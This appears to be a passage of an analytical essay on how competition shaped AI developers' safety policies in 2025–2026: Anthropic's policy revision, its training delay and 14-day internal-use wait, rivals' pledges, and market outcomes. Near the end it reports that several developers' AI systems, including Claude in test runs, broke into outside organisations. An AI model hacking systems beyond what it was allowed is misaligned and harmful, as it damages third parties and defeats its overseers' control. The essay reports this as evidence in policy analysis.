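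Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July, explains the company's change of policy as a response to a collective action problem, in which the danger to the world depends on what all developers do. If one developer paused to build safeguards and the others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer could no longer do safety research. Anthropic says this hasn't happened yet but looks likely enough to prepare for. It therefore loosened its policy before it had fallen behind its rivals, much as companies in the race models cut safety because of what they expect others to do.

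The policy now separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Its commitments and recommendations differ greatly for AI that could help a well-funded team design a new biological weapon. Anthropic recommends that developers of such AI make a strong case that neither misuse nor theft of the model would make a catastrophe significantly more likely. This would probably require security at about the fourth of the five levels defined by the think tank RAND. Anthropic itself promises to extend its existing protections to more uses, study the most worrying routes to a weapon, and share its findings with policymakers.

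Anthropic has also made what it calls "competitor-contingent commitments". These are meant to make it follow the stricter recommendations when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing so too.

The revision weakened a limit on the pace of development but required Anthropic to disclose more. The company now publishes reports on the risks of its models and aims to have outsiders review them. It also sets itself public safety goals, although it describes these as "not hard commitments".

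OpenAI had adopted a more direct clause in April 2025, when it revised its Preparedness Framework. The clause allowed OpenAI to relax its own requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind recommended some measures for the whole industry and warned that its own adoption of them might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

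Clauses like these give the least restrained developer a lot of influence. Suppose a company will accept a limit only if all four of its rivals do, and each rival has an independent 90 per cent chance of accepting it. The probability that the limit takes effect is 0.9⁴, or about 66 per cent. With nine rivals, it falls to 39 per cent. A single careless release by any developer could likewise trigger OpenAI's clause, but OpenAI has promised to stay more protective than that developer, so it could not lower its standards as far.

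### Why Anthropic dropped its pledge

A developer may loosen a policy because of its competitors, because it has changed its mind about the risk, or because a government wants it to. Only the first reason directly supports the evolutionary argument.

Anthropic itself pointed to competition. According to Semafor, an executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". In a statement quoted by Firstpost, the company cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation. These statements are good evidence but not conclusive, because the decision also makes it easier to earn money, and blaming rivals is a respectable way to explain it.

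A developer that loosened its policy only because of its rivals should want a strict law that applies to every developer. Anthropic's record is mixed. In November Amodei called for a law that would let the government block dangerous models, including those used only inside a company. But a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress, which Politico reported in October, was much weaker. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post about the company, the government could have halted a model only by showing a federal judge an imminent risk of more than a billion dollars in damage, or of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. Anthropic may have thought that a stricter bill couldn't pass, or it may have wanted less regulation than its public statements suggest.

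A changed view of the risk better explains Anthropic's earlier decision to release Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In February 2025, shortly before the planned release, members of the company's safety team warned Amodei that the model might help people make biological weapons. According to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which draws on reporting by Bloomberg, competitors were hurrying to release their own models, and Amodei was closing a funding round that valued the company at more than $61 billion. He still ordered more tests. After almost a week, the team concluded that the model was less powerful than it had feared, and Anthropic released it.

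The 2026 revision changed which risk Anthropic was trying to limit. Anthropic had aimed to keep the danger from its own models acceptably low, but is now concerned with the danger from all developers together. It did not justify the revision by arguing that AI had become safer, and it continued to recommend strict safeguards to the whole industry. Anthropic also says that it can't yet specify in detail which tests would show that a model had crossed a dangerous threshold. This is a reason to abandon an automatic trigger even without competitors, because a company can't reliably stop at a threshold it doesn't know how to detect.

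The Trump administration had been hostile to Anthropic's position on safety for months. In October 2025 the White House's AI adviser, David Sacks, accused the company's co-founder Jack Clark of using fear to obtain favourable regulation. In *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (2025), Semafor's Reed Albergotti judged that Clark and Amodei were sincere. In the month Anthropic revised its policy, it was also refusing the Pentagon's demand to drop its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. If it had been trying to please the government, it would more likely have dropped those limits.

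Competition is therefore the best-supported explanation, and the difficulty of writing a reliable trigger probably contributed. The government contributed mainly by failing to regulate Anthropic's rivals.

### Delays that developers accepted

Developers have also held models back despite pressure from rivals. Anthropic kept its Mythos model off the general market from February to June 2026. Tech Trenches quotes a post from October in which Amodei estimated that Anthropic had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by doing so. Anthropic had given up much less when it spent a week testing Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

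OpenAI halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September after its researchers raised safety concerns, as KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports. Zvi's blog post *AI #188* attributes the decision to alignment failures, meaning the model did not reliably behave as its developers intended. OpenAI released the cheaper GPT-6.1 Sol instead. Google was launching Gemini 4 Argon at the same price at about the same time, so OpenAI held back its best new model despite competition from a rival's launch. A later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in mid-November.

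On 30 November Anthropic announced several restraints. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) described them as voluntary and unilateral first steps towards the law he was proposing. He still considered it "both infeasible and undesirable" to stop AI development altogether. He didn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, he expected great benefits from the technology, and he believed companies could build it safely. He said Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.

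Anthropic moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and largest stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of data. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety by January, and that no particular incident prompted the decision.

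Anthropic is using the delay mainly to protect its models from theft and make them behave more reliably. It had already moved dozens of technical employees to this work and is now moving more than 100 others, including some senior team leaders. Mathur also reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company has set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and fixed more than 18,000 security flaws in its internal systems. Besides postponing the release, Anthropic is taking people off work that would make its models more capable.

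Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models, the most capable ones it builds, until its filters against misuse improve. Customers can still use the models it has already released. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* quotes Amodei saying that holding models back has led to "costly delays".

The third restraint applies to Anthropic's internal use of its models. After training a new frontier model, the company will wait 14 days before using it for research aimed at making future models more capable. Research on safety, alignment and security is exempt. The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then do the same. Anthropic calls the wait an experiment, and Amodei wants a law requiring every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days.

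Tech Trenches objects that outsiders can't check any of this. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see training begin. The company also decides for itself when its safety work is good enough and which research counts as safety research during the 14 days. Its existing products had stayed on schedule, and Fable 5.2 went on sale ten days before the company's stock-market listing.

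But the same blog post includes some of the best evidence that the delay is real. In a prospectus filed on 26 October, Anthropic told investors that it had recently chosen to delay pretraining "for more than a month". It listed the delay among its business risks and warned that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors". A false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, so the company had a strong reason to be accurate. The filing also shows that Anthropic expected restraint to put it at a disadvantage and accepted that.

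A short delay conflicts less with the evolutionary argument than a long one would. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes, 2026) quotes a news report in which Anthropic argued, earlier in 2026, that a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is" without producing the wider deliberation that was missing. Six weeks may be short enough to leave the front-runner in place. The decision therefore shows that a leading developer will give up part of its lead, but not that it would accept falling to third place.

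### What six weeks are worth

The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, estimated how much these steps would slow the arrival of dangerous AI. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that the six-week training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, about 5 to 7 per cent of the delay. He thinks the model behind this estimate slightly understates the effect.

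The figure is so small partly because Anthropic's other research continues. Its researchers can still look for better training methods and run smaller experiments, and the large training run can use whatever they have found by then when it starts in January.

The estimate concerns when dangerous capabilities will arrive. It doesn't measure how the delay will affect Anthropic's customer numbers, revenue or lead over its rivals. If Anthropic is three months ahead of its closest competitor and releases its next model six weeks late, it loses almost half of its lead, even if the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only three days. It may lose less if its engineers use the time to design a better model. The security work could also protect the lead, since a competitor that stole the model would catch up at once.

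The six weeks may also matter more than they would have a year earlier. METR, a non-profit research group, estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. At double the speed, a company that made no progress for six weeks would forgo as much as it once achieved in 12, or in about 8 to 18 across METR's range. Anthropic is still making progress, so it should lose less than that, but rivals that are speeding up in the same way can catch up more in six weeks than they could have before.

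This acceleration could also explain why Anthropic tightened its limits in November. Under its policy, a doubling in the overall rate of progress is grounds for stronger safeguards if automated research plausibly caused much of it and further acceleration seems likely. METR's report can't have prompted the training delay, because it came out on 5 November, ten days after the prospectus disclosed the delay. But Anthropic's managers could see the company's own data much earlier.

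The 14-day wait is shorter than the six-week delay but may slow AI more, because it applies to each new model. Lifland predicts that if Anthropic kept to it throughout a period of rapid AI-driven progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

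Lifland welcomes the waiting period but thinks Anthropic's measures fall far short of what is needed. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, much longer than the American lead over China. He would rather pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international agreement. On this view, the concessions one company can make without losing its position are too small to make the world safe.

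### How rivals responded

Rivals can imitate a developer's restraint as well as threaten it, as the argument supposes they do. Amodei calls this imitation a "Race to the Top". He says many people have joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. By his account, those companies become much more interested in the practice after a few candidates have done so. If he is right, restraint brings a developer better staff, which offsets some of its competitive disadvantage. This hiring advantage disappears when other developers adopt the practice, but the restraint will then have spread.

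Embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a company with roughly an employee's access, seem to have spread in this way. Anthropic committed in September to admitting them and OpenAI followed, as Zvi notes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. The White House then backed similar steps in an accord, signed by the main AI companies, that it described as morally binding.

But competition has limited what the evaluators can do. According to Zvi, the companies haven't given them full employee-level access, partly to protect intellectual property. Four researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic preparing METR's November report. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that the company redacted the most important evidence because it could have helped competitors speed up their own research. This made it harder for outsiders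 to judge whether the company was being careful enough, even though it had invited them in.

Zvi also criticises Anthropic's wider strategy of racing to stay in front, which he argues encourages its rivals to race as well. Amodei accepts that a leading company can pull others towards better practices more strongly, and that being ahead also speeds up the field. Zvi considers even the best current safety practices woefully inadequate. On his view, rivals may copy both Anthropic's embedded evaluators and its speed, and the speed could do more harm than the evaluators do good.

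Rivals have offered more verbal support than firm commitments in response to Amodei's calls for a slowdown. Demis Hassabis, Sam Altman and Elon Musk all supported his September call, though Hassabis was more cautious than the other two, according to Goertzel (2026) in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”*. Kanchwala reports in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* that Altman backed safety evaluations, independent auditors and shared standards, but said that pacing did not mean stopping innovation. The White House opposed a slowdown, and according to ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, Trump called the idea a conspiracy. Government pressure worked against restraint at that point, but within weeks the administration was asking the companies to agree on safety standards.

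OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future* on the day of Amodei's second essay. In it, OpenAI argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and proposes a starting point for shared safety standards. Tech Trenches reports that OpenAI promised to give up superintelligence if the alternative was losing control of it, and called on the other leading developers to promise the same. But the statement sets no numerical threshold, timetable or means of enforcement. Few actions would therefore clearly break the promise, and Anthropic has little assurance from it that OpenAI, its main rival, will slow down when Anthropic does.

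In June, Anthropic pledged to slow down if every rival did the same. Tech Trenches dismissed the pledge as one Anthropic would never have to keep, since at least one rival was bound to refuse. Anthropic's November delay doesn't depend on rivals slowing down too, so on this point the company became more restrained within six months.

### Whether restrained developers have lost ground

Anthropic has kept the lead despite its restraint. Zvi's *AI #195* reports that in November, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 was three points ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on Artificial Analysis's index. The two models were level on the research group Epoch AI's index. These rankings measure capability, not each company's share of sales.

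Investors haven't abandoned Anthropic either. Its valuation reached $2 trillion on its first day of trading, Scripps News reports, and later settled at around $1.3 trillion. On the day Amodei announced the training delay, the shares rose by 15.9 per cent. A rise that large makes it unlikely that investors saw the delay as a disaster, but it doesn't show that they welcomed it. They could already have read about the delay in the prospectus, and Tech Trenches notes that index funds had to buy the shares that day because MSCI was adding them to its global indexes.

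While its promise to pause was still in force, Anthropic's annualised revenue grew from $1.4 billion in March 2025 to nearly $4.5 billion in July, according to Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei* (2025). The growth shows that customers didn't mind the promise, but the promise had not forced Anthropic into a long pause, so these figures don't show whether the company could have afforded one.

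Anthropic's growth also has explanations unrelated to restraint. Most of its revenue came from businesses that built its models into their own products, so it may have chosen a better market than companies that relied on consumer chatbots. It also raised large sums from investors and recruited well. Restraint may have helped with recruitment, as Amodei claims, but Zvi suspects that some candidates praise Anthropic's practices because they think this will help them get hired. Timing also matters, since a new model can put any leading company ahead for a few weeks.

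It is also hard to tell which developers are restrained. Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed that their AI systems had broken into outside organisations, according to KTVU. Anthropic staff reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that Claude had hacked three organisations. A developer with the strictest written policy in the industry can still build systems that ignore limits, so comparing developers by their policies may misclassify the systems customers use.

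The Price equation separates the effect of developers changing their own limits from the effect of restrained developers losing market share. The best-documented changes are of the first kind, and they include both loosening and tightening. This fits the prediction that restraint can decline because developers loosen their limits, but the November decisions don't fit a steady decline.

The record also mostly covers leading companies. Anthropic could keep Mythos off the market for four months because it was several months ahead, and its models still ranked first in November. A developer already two months behind would have been six months behind after the same wait, which is as far as Chinese models sometimes trail American ones. Customers might not have waited for it to catch up.
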